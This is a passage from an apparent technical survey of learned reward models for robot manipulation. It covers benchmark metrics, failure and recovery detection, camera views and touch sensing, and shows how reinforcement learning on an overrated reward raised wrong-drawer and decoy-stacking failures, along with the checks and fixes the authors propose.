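$$\mathrm{VOC}=\rho\big((v_1,\dots,v_N),\,(t_1,\dots,t_N)\big)$$

VOC is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before it, near 0 if the scores have no relation to time, and −1 if they fall throughout. Because VOC uses ranks, which ignore the size of each step, a score that rises quickly at first and slowly later can still get a 1. Some benchmarks instead use the ordinary correlation between the raw scores and time, which is highest when the score rises at a steady rate.

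A program that ignores the video and returns the fraction of the recording that has passed gets a perfect VOC of 1.000 with either formula. Liang and colleagues included such a program in the benchmark that accompanies their survey, and none of the reward models matched its score.

An accurate model can get a lower VOC than one whose score simply rises with time. If the robot drops the cup on the way to the shelf, picks it up again and finishes, a model that tracks this correctly might score five frames as 0, 40, 10, 50 and 100. Because the score falls between the second and third frames, its VOC is 0.9, while a score that always rises gets 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the scores with labels that fall during mistakes. A low VOC on clean demonstrations is still a bad sign, but a high one may only mean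 that the score rises with time.

Playing a video backwards can reveal whether a reward model is only tracking elapsed time. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) plays a successful rollout forwards and then in reverse, as one continuous video. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the paper's measure, Cycle-VOC, averages how well the score follows the expected direction in each half. If a model only tracks time, its score keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the first half, −1 for the second and 0 overall. But models such as ReWiND train on rewound clips, so they may do well on this test without being good at recognising real accidents.

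### Labels that withdraw credit

RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. The recordings come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs policies on standard tasks with real robots, so they show real setbacks and failures caused by the policies themselves. Up to three cameras recorded each rollout, and each view counts as a video, so there are fewer rollouts than videos.

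For each task, the researchers listed the conditions in the instruction, such as the right object, the right destination and, where it matters, the right order. Annotators then marked when the robot met a condition, failed an attempt or undid earlier work in each recording. A program turned these marks into a score over time. If a placement has to last, its credit disappears when the robot undoes it. In one recording, a robot that is putting books back sweeps the whole shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the score drops to zero. A second reference score, which adds up completed actions and never takes credit away, ends at 0.25.

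RRM-Bench-1K tests task fulfilment, so it covers only part of execution quality and safety. For the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", rollouts A (a clean placement), C (the bowl falls on the way) and D (the robot drops the cup and it lands upright) would probably all end with full credit. The fallen bowl would lower the label only if the instruction included a condition about the bowl.

The benchmark groups difficult recordings into four contrasts:

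| Contrast | Example from the benchmark | Equivalent in the cup task | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | The gripper opens over the shelf, but the cup is still on the table | A lower score than for a rollout that has the effect |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | The cup goes on the wrong shelf | A lower score than for a rollout that follows the instruction |
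| Lost achievement | The robot sweeps away a shelf with a book on it | The robot places the cup, then knocks it off | The score falls when the cup does |
| Hidden decisive view | A wrist camera does not show what went into a drawer | The camera cannot see the shelf | The model abstains or becomes less certain |

The correct response is always an ordering or an abstention rather than a particular number, so the same test works for models with different kinds of output. The first three contrasts are rare in ordinary recordings, but the fourth is common, since 36% of the videos give only partial or insufficient evidence about the task.

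### Counting falls

The main test compares frames one second apart. Liang and colleagues label steps as rises or falls in the task state, skip those where nothing changes, and check whether the model's score moved in the same direction. An unchanged score counts as a miss. The test has 17,381 steps, of which 1,702 (9.8%) are falls.

Two numbers describe how well a model detects falls. Precision P is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall R is the share of real falls that the model predicts. F1 combines them:

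$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. On falls, RoboReward-4B has a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044, which gives an F1 of 0.072. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, has the highest F1 from a single camera view, at 0.366. Its precision is 0.736, but its recall is 0.244, so it missed about three quarters of the falls.

Accuracy is misleading here because a program that always predicts a rise is right on 90.2% of steps, more than any of the 27 evaluators in the study. That program has an F1 of 0.95 on rises and 0 on falls, and the average of the two, called Macro-F1, is 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised single-view reward models had a lower Macro-F1. A program that always predicts a fall would have an F1 of 0.18 on falls. RoboReward-4B scores below 0.18, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores about twice that figure.

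In the table, "ranking" is Kendall's τ between the final scores of rollouts of the same task and how completely those rollouts fulfilled the instruction. VLAC-Cut is a reward model trained on robot videos that include failures and recoveries.

| Evaluator, single view | VOC | Ranking | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robo-Dopamine (8B) | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
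| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Among the specialised models, VOC poorly predicts how well a model detects falls. The rank correlation between VOC and fall-detection F1 is 0.38, and in 52 of 153 pairs of models, the model with the higher VOC has the lower F1.

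Some of the low numbers reflect how the study used the models. To get a curve from RoboReward's grades, Liang and colleagues had it grade 16 progressively longer opening segments of each video. With only five grades available, its output stayed the same on 73% of steps. Robo-Dopamine received one view copied three times and a blank goal image instead of its usual inputs, which may help explain why its VOC is so far below what its developers reported. When the researchers supplied the other camera views, its F1 on falls rose from 0.211 to 0.239.

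The labels also affect the result. About half of the falls, 863, mark the end of a failed attempt, when the labelling program removes the temporary credit it gave during the attempt. If a robot reaches for the cup and misses, a model whose score never rose has no temporary credit to remove, but the test still counts a missed fall. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and those come from seven rollouts.

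### Whole rollouts and single moments

Final scores were much more reliable than second-to-second changes in score. In 28 tasks, the rollouts differed in how much of the task the robot completed. For each of these tasks, Liang and colleagues picked the rollout with the highest final score. This was the most complete rollout in 85% of tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and 75% with Flora-Rewarder's, compared with 44% for a random choice.

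They also ranked all the rollouts by final score and kept the top tenth, as a developer might do to filter training data. A random selection would contain 47% fully completed rollouts. All the rollouts selected by Robometer were fully completed, as were 93% of RoboReward's and 90% of Flora-Rewarder's. RoboReward is therefore a good filter, although it detects almost no falls. ProcVLM and VLAC-8B were no use as filters, since only 45% and 40% of their selected rollouts were fully completed.

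VLAC-Cut has the best F1 on falls among the specialised single-view models, but its final scores for failed rollouts are often too high. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed rollouts with missing effects or broken constraints and checked whether the final score reached the median for completed rollouts of the same task. VLAC-Cut's score did in 50% of cases, compared with 9% for Robometer and 3% (one rollout) for Flora-Rewarder.

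The filtering results apply only to whether the robot completes the task, not to how carefully it does so. A filter based on final scores would probably remove E, in which the robot stops early, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to remove C. If many demonstrations in a data set finish the task but hit something on the way, the filtered set could contain as many collisions as the original.

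Several comparisons suggest that moment-by-moment scores follow the appearance of progress. In 131 rollouts, the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state on most of these rollouts. However, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so this is weak evidence on its own. The difference between drops and wrong placements is clearer evidence.

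### Drops and wrong placements

A reward model can recognise a dropped cup as a setback with little use of the instruction, because the cup leaves the gripper, falls and often ends up on its side. If the robot instead puts the cup on the wrong shelf, the model can find the mistake only by comparing the shelf in the image with the one in the instruction, since the grasp, movement and release all look as they would in a success.

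The results fit this explanation. When Liang and colleagues gave the seven general-purpose VLMs a whole video at once, the models detected 12–39% of the falls after a drop or a failed release, but only 0–6% of those after a placement at a wrong destination. The models predicted a fall on 1.9–3.9% of all steps, so their results on wrong placements are close to chance.

Specialised models did better on wrong placements. Robometer's recall on these was 19 percentage points above its overall rate of predicting falls, possibly because its training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction. But no specialised model detected more than half of these falls. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 54 such falls.

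In one recording, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion, and several specialised models lower their scores at the release but then raise them again. In another, a robot makes a watering motion without watering the plant, and the can later tips over. Six of the nine models shown keep or raise their scores after the failed watering.

The VLMs detected more falls when they had to choose which of two frames was closer to completion, but they also raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall rose from 0.244 to 0.355, while its precision fell from 0.736 to 0.326. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if the score controls an emergency stop, but in training they would penalize the robot for many harmless movements.

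C partly resembles both kinds of mistake. An object visibly falls, as in a drop, but the cup keeps moving towards the right place, so the task appears to be going well. RRM-Bench-1K has no label for damage to other objects, so its results don't show whether models would lower their scores for C.

### Errors followed by recovery

A robot that drops something may pick it up again, try and fail, or continue without trying. *RoboValue* tests whether a reward model's scores distinguish these outcomes. It has 2,792 test recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots. People operated the robots in every recording, including during the mistakes, so the failures are more controlled but possibly less natural than those of a learned policy.

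For each initial mistake, Liu and colleagues recorded three continuations. A correct model must meet every condition in a row:

| Continuation | During the mistake | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries on without correcting it | Score falls | No overall rise |
| The robot corrects it | Score falls | Rises during the attempt and again once the correction has worked |
| The robot tries to correct it and fails | Score falls | Rises during the attempt, then falls once the failure is visible |

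To decide whether a score rises or falls during a stage s, they compare every earlier moment i with every later moment j:

$$D_s=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j(v_j-v_i)}{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j|v_j-v_i|}$$

The weight w is the length of time a sample represents. D is 1 if every change is upward and −1 if every change is downward, so one noisy frame does not decide the result. A model that guessed each direction at random would pass only about one continuation in six.

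The leaderboard combines this test with a measure of how precisely the largest drop in score marks the start of the mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 for following progress but 12.8 for failure and recovery. Among models without a demonstration of the task, Flora-Rewarder had the best failure and recovery score, 15.6, while RoboReward-8B scored −13.2. Liu and colleagues thus found the same weakness that appeared on RRM-Bench-1K, using different robots, tasks and labels.

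Their first row matches C most closely, provided the annotators count a fallen bowl as a mistake. The score would have to drop when the bowl falls and not recover merely because the cup gets closer to the shelf.

ReSTEP, a data set by Wang and colleagues, has more recordings but only two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. All 3,156 rollouts end in success, but 263 contain a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, marked frame by frame. A model therefore can't identify the flawed rollouts from the outcome. Such recordings could be used to test execution quality directly, by checking whether a reward model scores a rollout with a drop lower than a clean one when both succeed.

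Wang and colleagues use the marks for a narrower purpose, which is to build progress labels that fall during a mistake. The label falls by

$$\beta=\min\!\Big(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\Big)$$

per frame, where α is the rate at which it was rising before, v is the progress at that moment and L is the length of the mistake in frames. If the label had reached 0.50 at a rate of 0.002 per frame, a mistake of 60 frames would bring it down to 0.38. An empty grasp and a drop that breaks the bottle would get the same reduction if they lasted equally long. After the mistake, the label climbs faster so that it still reaches the planned value at the end of the stage.

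The paper's own model, REMORA, had an average error of 3.3 percentage points on the bottle task, compared with 3.5 for an earlier model, SARM, though SARM ordered the frames slightly better. These averages cover whole rollouts, and marked mistakes make up only about 3% of the bottle task's labelled frames, so a model could miss many of them with little effect on its result.

### When the camera misses the decisive moment

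A reward model should distinguish a failed execution from one whose outcome the camera doesn't show. In one recording from RRM-Bench-1K, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gives a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which doesn't show the placement. A developer who filtered by the wrist-camera score would throw away a good demonstration.

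Liang and colleagues compared 347 videos that had poor views with better views of the same rollouts. Of 26 evaluators, 24 had a lower macro-F1 on the poor views, by up to 0.129. On 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task, six of the seven VLMs still labeled 55–99% of steps as progress when asked to compare two frames.

That last result is partly due to the prompt, which allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same VLMs scored the whole video, their scores barely changed. This is sensible when the video contains no evidence, but it counted as an error because the task was progressing out of view. None of the 27 evaluators could report missing evidence in this study, so the experiment doesn't show whether a VLM could recognise a useless view if the prompt allowed that answer. ProgressLM, a progress model outside the test, can answer "unanswerable", but it does so when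 the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when the camera faces the wrong way.

Extra cameras help if the model can combine them. With three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 on a subset of the recordings. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, and they did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with one good view alone. However, all seven models tested changed their predictions more often when a different camera came first than when the same input was repeated.

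Letting a reward model abstain is especially useful for safety constraints. If the bowl is out of frame, a low harm estimate may only mean that no collision was visible. A model that outputs a single number has to score the hidden bowl as either safe or fallen. A separate "not visible" output would let a developer exclude the rollout or ask a person to check it.

### What touch can add

Scores based only on vision cannot detect many failures, because some facts are missing from every camera view. A light grip and a crushing grip on a rigid cup can look the same. Cameras may also miss the cup slipping a millimetre between the fingers, or standing so unsteadily on the shelf that the next vibration will tip it over. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, argues that tasks such as inserting pegs and folding cloth need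 measures of force, slip and jamming.

A few systems use touch or contact. SkillWeaver gives contact information to the VLM that judges each step. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) learn the reward itself from touch, which they believe nobody had done before. Each of the gripper's two fingers carries a sensor that maps how its surface deforms under pressure and sideways force. The model takes up to 16 pairs of these maps from the rollout so far and predicts task progress. They train it the way ReWiND is trained, but also include real failed attempts, labelled zero.

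The touch model's scores differ from a vision model's once the robot makes contact. In a gear assembly task, the score from a camera-based ReWiND model stopped rising when the gripper reached the gear, while the touch model's score kept rising until the robot finished. The touch model also transferred better to new object positions, because a firm grasp produces similar touch readings wherever the object is.

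Training with the touch score raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56% in simulation, and success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97% on a real robot. The real robot's comparison policy learned only from whether each attempt succeeded, so some of the gain may come from having any score during the attempt, rather than from touch specifically. In simulation, the comparison policy already had rewards for reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object, so the benefit of touch is easier to isolate. A simpler touch reward, based only on whether the robot had grasped the object, helped less than the learned one.

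TaRL still measures progress, and it can't enforce a limit on force. Before the maps m enter the model, Wu and colleagues divide them by the largest absolute value in the sequence:

$$\tilde m_k=\frac{m_k}{\max_j |m_j|}$$

If the robot squeezes ten times as hard and the sensor surface deforms ten times as much throughout, the result is the same. Wu and colleagues chose this so that the model would work with different objects. To recognise excessive force, a model would need the original values, as well as labels that mark hard grips as bad.

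The position of the sensors also matters. Finger sensors could help with D, because the shelf takes a cup's weight before the fingers open when a robot sets it down, but not when the robot drops it. Finger sensors would not register the arm hitting the bowl in C, because that contact is elsewhere on the robot. They also could not show whether the cup that the robot leaves partly over the edge in B is about to fall, because the fingers no longer touch it.

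Labels for these faults are scarce, as are the sensors. Liang and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks for reward models, including their own, and none has force, near misses or placement stability as its stated target. Suboptimal-Value-Bench comes closer than most to testing execution quality, with 800 rollouts that test how scores respond to hesitation and retries. Liu and colleagues also mention Eval-Actions, which compares predicted execution quality with human judgements, but people watching a video can't directly sense grip force either.

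Some benchmarks designed to evaluate robot policies take measurements that could become labels for a reward model. RoboEval measures contact stability, and SafeStage checks for small clearance violations, which are a kind of near miss. Placement stability may be the easiest label to add on a real robot. After the robot releases a cup on a shelf, the experimenter could keep the camera running, nudge the shelf and record whether the cup stays standing.

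## What happens when a policy is trained on the score

Tests on recorded rollouts cover only behaviour that already exists. Training a policy on the score changes its behaviour, and the new rollouts may contain more of the cases that the reward model gets wrong. How quickly these cases increase depends on how the developer uses the score.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Suppose a policy makes a certain mistake in 5% of its rollouts, and the reward model always gives rollouts with that mistake its highest score. If the developer keeps the top-scoring half of the rollouts, those with the mistake make up 10% of the kept data. If the developer keeps every rollout but gives those with the mistake three times the weight of the others, they make up about 14% of the total weight. If the robot draws ten candidate action sequences and executes the one with the highest score, it makes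 the mistake about 40% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the ten contains it.

In reinforcement learning, a mistake that the score rewards becomes more common after each update. The next batch then contains more of it to reward, and its share of the batch can approach 100%. The policy can also find overrated behaviour that was not in any recording, such as the humanoid's rush to the wheelchair in *Into My Arms*.

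This order is only a rule of thumb. A filter that kept the top 5% of these recordings would keep only recordings of the mistake. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 20,992 simulated attempts to open a drawer, scored with Robometer. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 17% of the attempts, but these failures made up 61% of the 256 highest-scoring attempts and 13 of the top 16.

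Weighting can also make a policy worse. After one of their starting policies went through a round of imitation learning on examples weighted by Robometer's scores, its wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. Most of their work, however, is on reinforcement learning.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues asked whether a policy can improve at its task while also learning a mistake that the reward model overrates. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The simulator measured each drawer's position, so the outcome labels didn't depend on any reward model.

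The starting policy was a diffusion policy, a network that refines random numbers into a short sequence of actions over several steps. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's probability of success at the last of eight video frames. In others, it was RoboReward-8B's expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For comparison, a third group of runs used the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer was open.

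Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

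All five runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures. Under the simulator's signal, success clearly rose, but the small increase in wrong-object failures is within the margin of error. The runs shared the task, the starting policy and the training algorithm, so the reward explains the difference. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward and found the same effect.

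The published recipe in the third row rewards progress at each step, penalises time and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The wrong-object failures also crossed it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes. The time penalty therefore favours the wrong drawer even more.

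Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, with no extra training on the real hardware. Each figure below comes from 120 attempts, spread over three training runs where the policy had been trained further.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
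| Trained with the simulator's signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose by 6.7 points after Robometer training, which could be chance given the number of attempts.

### How the reward model passed its accuracy test

Before training with a reward model, a developer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. Robometer passed this check on the starting policy's attempts, scoring a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850.

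This figure mixes two comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough, and successes outscored these with probability 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, which successes outscored with probability 0.539, barely better than chance. Weighted by the number of failures of each kind, the two give the overall figure:

$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850$$

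Luo and colleagues rescored a set of videos with different instructions to test what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", every kind of drawer attempt scored close to zero, so the instruction did affect the score. But videos of the middle drawer opening scored 0.68 with the correct instruction and 0.75 when the instruction named the top drawer. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not distinguish between the two drawers. Its training pairs videos with instructions from other tasks, and these mismatched pairs may be too easy to tell from correct ones. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

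### Which outcomes grow

A wrong-object failure can become more common even if the reward model scores successes higher. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that maximises the score r but penalises the policy π for moving away from its starting point π₀:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is a measure of how different the two policies' rollouts are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy keeps the starting policy's rollouts and multiplies the probability of each rollout τ by a factor that grows with its score:

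$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of rollouts, handles the wrong object in 10% and stalls in 50%. The scores below are invented, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 66% |
| Wrong object | 10% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 14% |
| Stalling | 50% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 20% |

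Each new share is the starting share multiplied by its factor, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. Success and wrong-object failures both score above the starting average of 0.44, so their shares grow and the share of stalling shrinks. In general, when the training pressure is weak, an outcome's share grows if its average score is higher than the average of the rollouts it can replace.

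With more pressure, the wrong-object share keeps growing until the policy's average score reaches 0.7. It then shrinks, because wrong-object attempts are competing mostly with successes. With β at 0.1, success reaches 91% and the wrong-object share falls to 8%. The problem is therefore worst for a policy that still often fails in ways that score low, like the policy in the drawer experiment and many others that developers want to improve.

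This recovery depends on every success outscoring every wrong-object failure. But scores vary within each outcome, and if some wrong-object failures have the highest scores, strong pressure to raise the score favours them over successes. Luo and colleagues saw this when they left the network unchanged and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed random inputs to it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice such a drop in successes, whereas in the main experiment the success rate was rising.

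The formula only approximates the training of a whole network, which can learn behaviour that the starting policy never produced. For the drawer policy trained with Robometer, the formula gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight runs. With another reward, a classifier trained on the simulator's outcomes, it gave a 33-point rise in success, about twice the measured rise. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the rise in score that each training run had reached, so these figures test the explanation but aren't forecasts.

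### Predictions for a stacking task

The direction of the change can be predicted because it depends only on the starting policy's rollouts and their scores. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either a similar red or a distinct blue, stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked, and stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target.

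Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions. Luo and colleagues fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, similar decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
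| Target in second position, similar decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, both decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training with Robometer as the reward raised success to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's record of whether the robot had stacked the target eliminated decoy stacks, so the policy could learn the task without that mistake.

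The forecast depends on choosing the right competitors. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts. A developer who compared them with that average would have predicted more decoy stacks, but the decoy stacks disappeared. Luo and colleagues had to know that the policy was choosing between two positions, which may be harder to work out for a general-purpose policy in a cluttered kitchen.

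### Checking and repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer records the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the rollouts and compares the average score of a known fault with that of its competitors. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, whereas a training run took 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. The rule correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the check covers only faults that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes.

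They also found a fix for the drawer and stacking tasks. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-renders the video and sends it to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer closed. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success reached 82%. Policies trained with the fix also had fewer wrong-object failures on the real robot, 10.8% compared with 24.2%.

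The repair would make the problem worse for a bystander object. In rollout C, the program would stand the fallen bowl upright again before the frames reached Robometer. The reward would no longer include credit for acting on the wrong object, but the repair would also remove all evidence of damage to it.

Luo and colleagues tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because another drawer had moved more than 1 mm in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A rule against disturbing other objects needs a tolerance that the policy can meet at least some of the time.

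### Could careless execution grow in the same way?

None of these experiments scored quality or safety, so applying the rule to careless execution is an inference, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of fault. Suppose the 10% of wrong-object rollouts in the earlier example are replaced by rollouts like C, and the reward model scores them 0.8, the same as a clean success, because it doesn't detect that the bowl was knocked over. With β at 0.5, clean successes grow from 40% to 64% and rollouts like C from 10% to 16%. A test that checks only the cup shows success rising from 50% to 80%, even though the robot knocks over the bowl more often.

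Here the proportion of successes with a fallen bowl stays at one in five, because the score does not favour the collision. If the direct path past the bowl were quicker and the reward penalised time, rollouts like C would score higher than clean ones and that proportion would grow too. Dropping the cup and setting it down are also alternative ways to finish the same movement. If the drop scored slightly higher, training could replace careful placements with drops without changing the success rate.

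Luo and colleagues measured something close to this case. In some attempts, the robot opened the middle drawer as instructed but also pulled out the upper one, so it succeeded with a side effect. Over eight runs with Robometer, the share of such attempts rose by 5.1 percentage points, about half of the total gain in success. It also rose by 3.7 points under the simulator's signal, which measured the middle drawer accurately and ignored the upper one. Side effects can therefore become more common as success increases, even when the reward measures the task accurately.

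The inference is weaker for accidents. The policy can repeat the act of pulling a particular drawer, but a collision may come from unsteady movement that training reduces for other reasons. Whether collisions rise or fall would then depend on which effect is stronger, unless training also limits them with a constraint.

### Giving productive movements more weight

Imitation learning puts less optimization pressure on the score, and developers often use reward models there to reduce the influence of poor demonstrations. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for T-shirt folding. Labels based on elapsed time work badly for this task because people take very different amounts of time to flatten the shirt. In the paper's data, a fully flattened shirt could have a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

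People marked where each stage of the task begins and ends in the demonstrations, and these marks were used to calculate the average share of time each stage takes. If flattening the shirt runs from 0.1 to 0.5 of an average demonstration, every demonstration is labeled 0.5 when the shirt is flat, however long that took. The reward model first predicts the stage and then how far the robot has got within it.

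To train the policy, they compare the predicted progress φ at the start of a short segment with the progress one action sequence later. The gain g sets the weight w of that segment in imitation learning:

$$w=\begin{cases}0 & g<0\\[0.5ex] \operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\dfrac{g-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\Big) & 0\le g\le\kappa\\[1.5ex] 1 & g>\kappa\end{cases}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains, κ is a threshold for clearly good segments, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the mean gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a segment that gains 0.01 has a weight of 0.25 and one that gains 0.03 has a weight of 0.75, as long as neither exceeds the threshold. The policy doesn't learn from segments that lose progress.

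The resulting policy folded the shirt in 83% of attempts when the shirt started flat and 67% when it started crumpled. With plain imitation, the rates were 8% and 0%. These success rates don't show whether the robot handled the shirt more gently. The weights depend only on progress, so a segment in which the arm hits something while the folding progresses keeps its full weight.

The choice of data for the reward model has a similar effect. Annotators marked serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, and Chen and colleagues left out every demonstration that contained one. This kept bad examples from receiving rising progress labels, but it also left the model no examples from which to learn that hitting the table is bad. The marks would have been useful labels for a separate safety output.

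### Telling the policy how good each example was

A developer can also keep all the demonstrations and tell the policy which ones were good, which is called conditioning. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared conditioning with weighting and filtering, using 5,000 simulated demonstrations in which human operators sometimes hesitated or took detours. After pretraining on these, each of three VLAs learned 24 other tasks from a further 354 demonstrations.

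Their quality scores come from the simulator's object positions and contacts. A short segment scores well if it makes a lot of progress, and a whole demonstration scores well if most of its segments make some progress. To condition the policy, they sort the scores into five equal groups and add a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. When the robot is in use, the instruction always includes tag 5. Torne and colleagues also put scores into the instruction, but their scores came from people judging separate criteria.

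The table shows success with tags for whole demonstrations, based on a progress measure that gives separate credit for approaching an object and for moving it.

| VLA | Plain imitation | With quality tags | Mean relative gain over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 3.9% (standard deviation 5.8) |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 23.4% (45.4) |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 5.6% (5.4) |

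The first two columns of results are from a single training run. Across all nine runs, conditioning beat plain imitation six times, tied once and lost twice. Conditioning helped on average, but the gains varied too much to count on for any particular model. On a real robot, conditioning succeeded in 32.5% of 240 attempts and plain pretraining in 31.7%, a difference of two successes. Filtering worked better than conditioning for X-VLA in every matched comparison, so no method was best for all three models.

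The scores did contain useful information. For SmolVLA and X-VLA, training on the higher-scoring half of the data, with the same progress measure, raised success by 1 to 6 percentage points over training on a random half. The scores also correlated moderately with human annotations, at 0.53 to 0.61 for the two progress measures. But the annotators had marked unproductive periods, so they were judging efficiency rather than care.

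Yan and colleagues measured only success, and they note that their labels don't explicitly encode safety and may undervalue preparation and recovery. An operator who knocked over a bowl without slowing down could get a 5, while one who paused to avoid it could get a 3. The tag prompts the policy to make steady progress, which is narrower than its name suggests.

### Removing credit from poor segments

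A successful rollout may contain movements the policy shouldn't repeat. This is common when a person can take over the robot during training. The policy starts to go wrong, the person corrects it, and the task succeeds. If the only reward comes at the end, the learning algorithm passes part of it back to every earlier action, including those that made the person step in.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small progress model, trained on 20 demonstrations of each task, to look for these actions. If predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before the takeover, the method marks a poor segment there. The segment ends when progress starts to rise steadily again or the person takes over.

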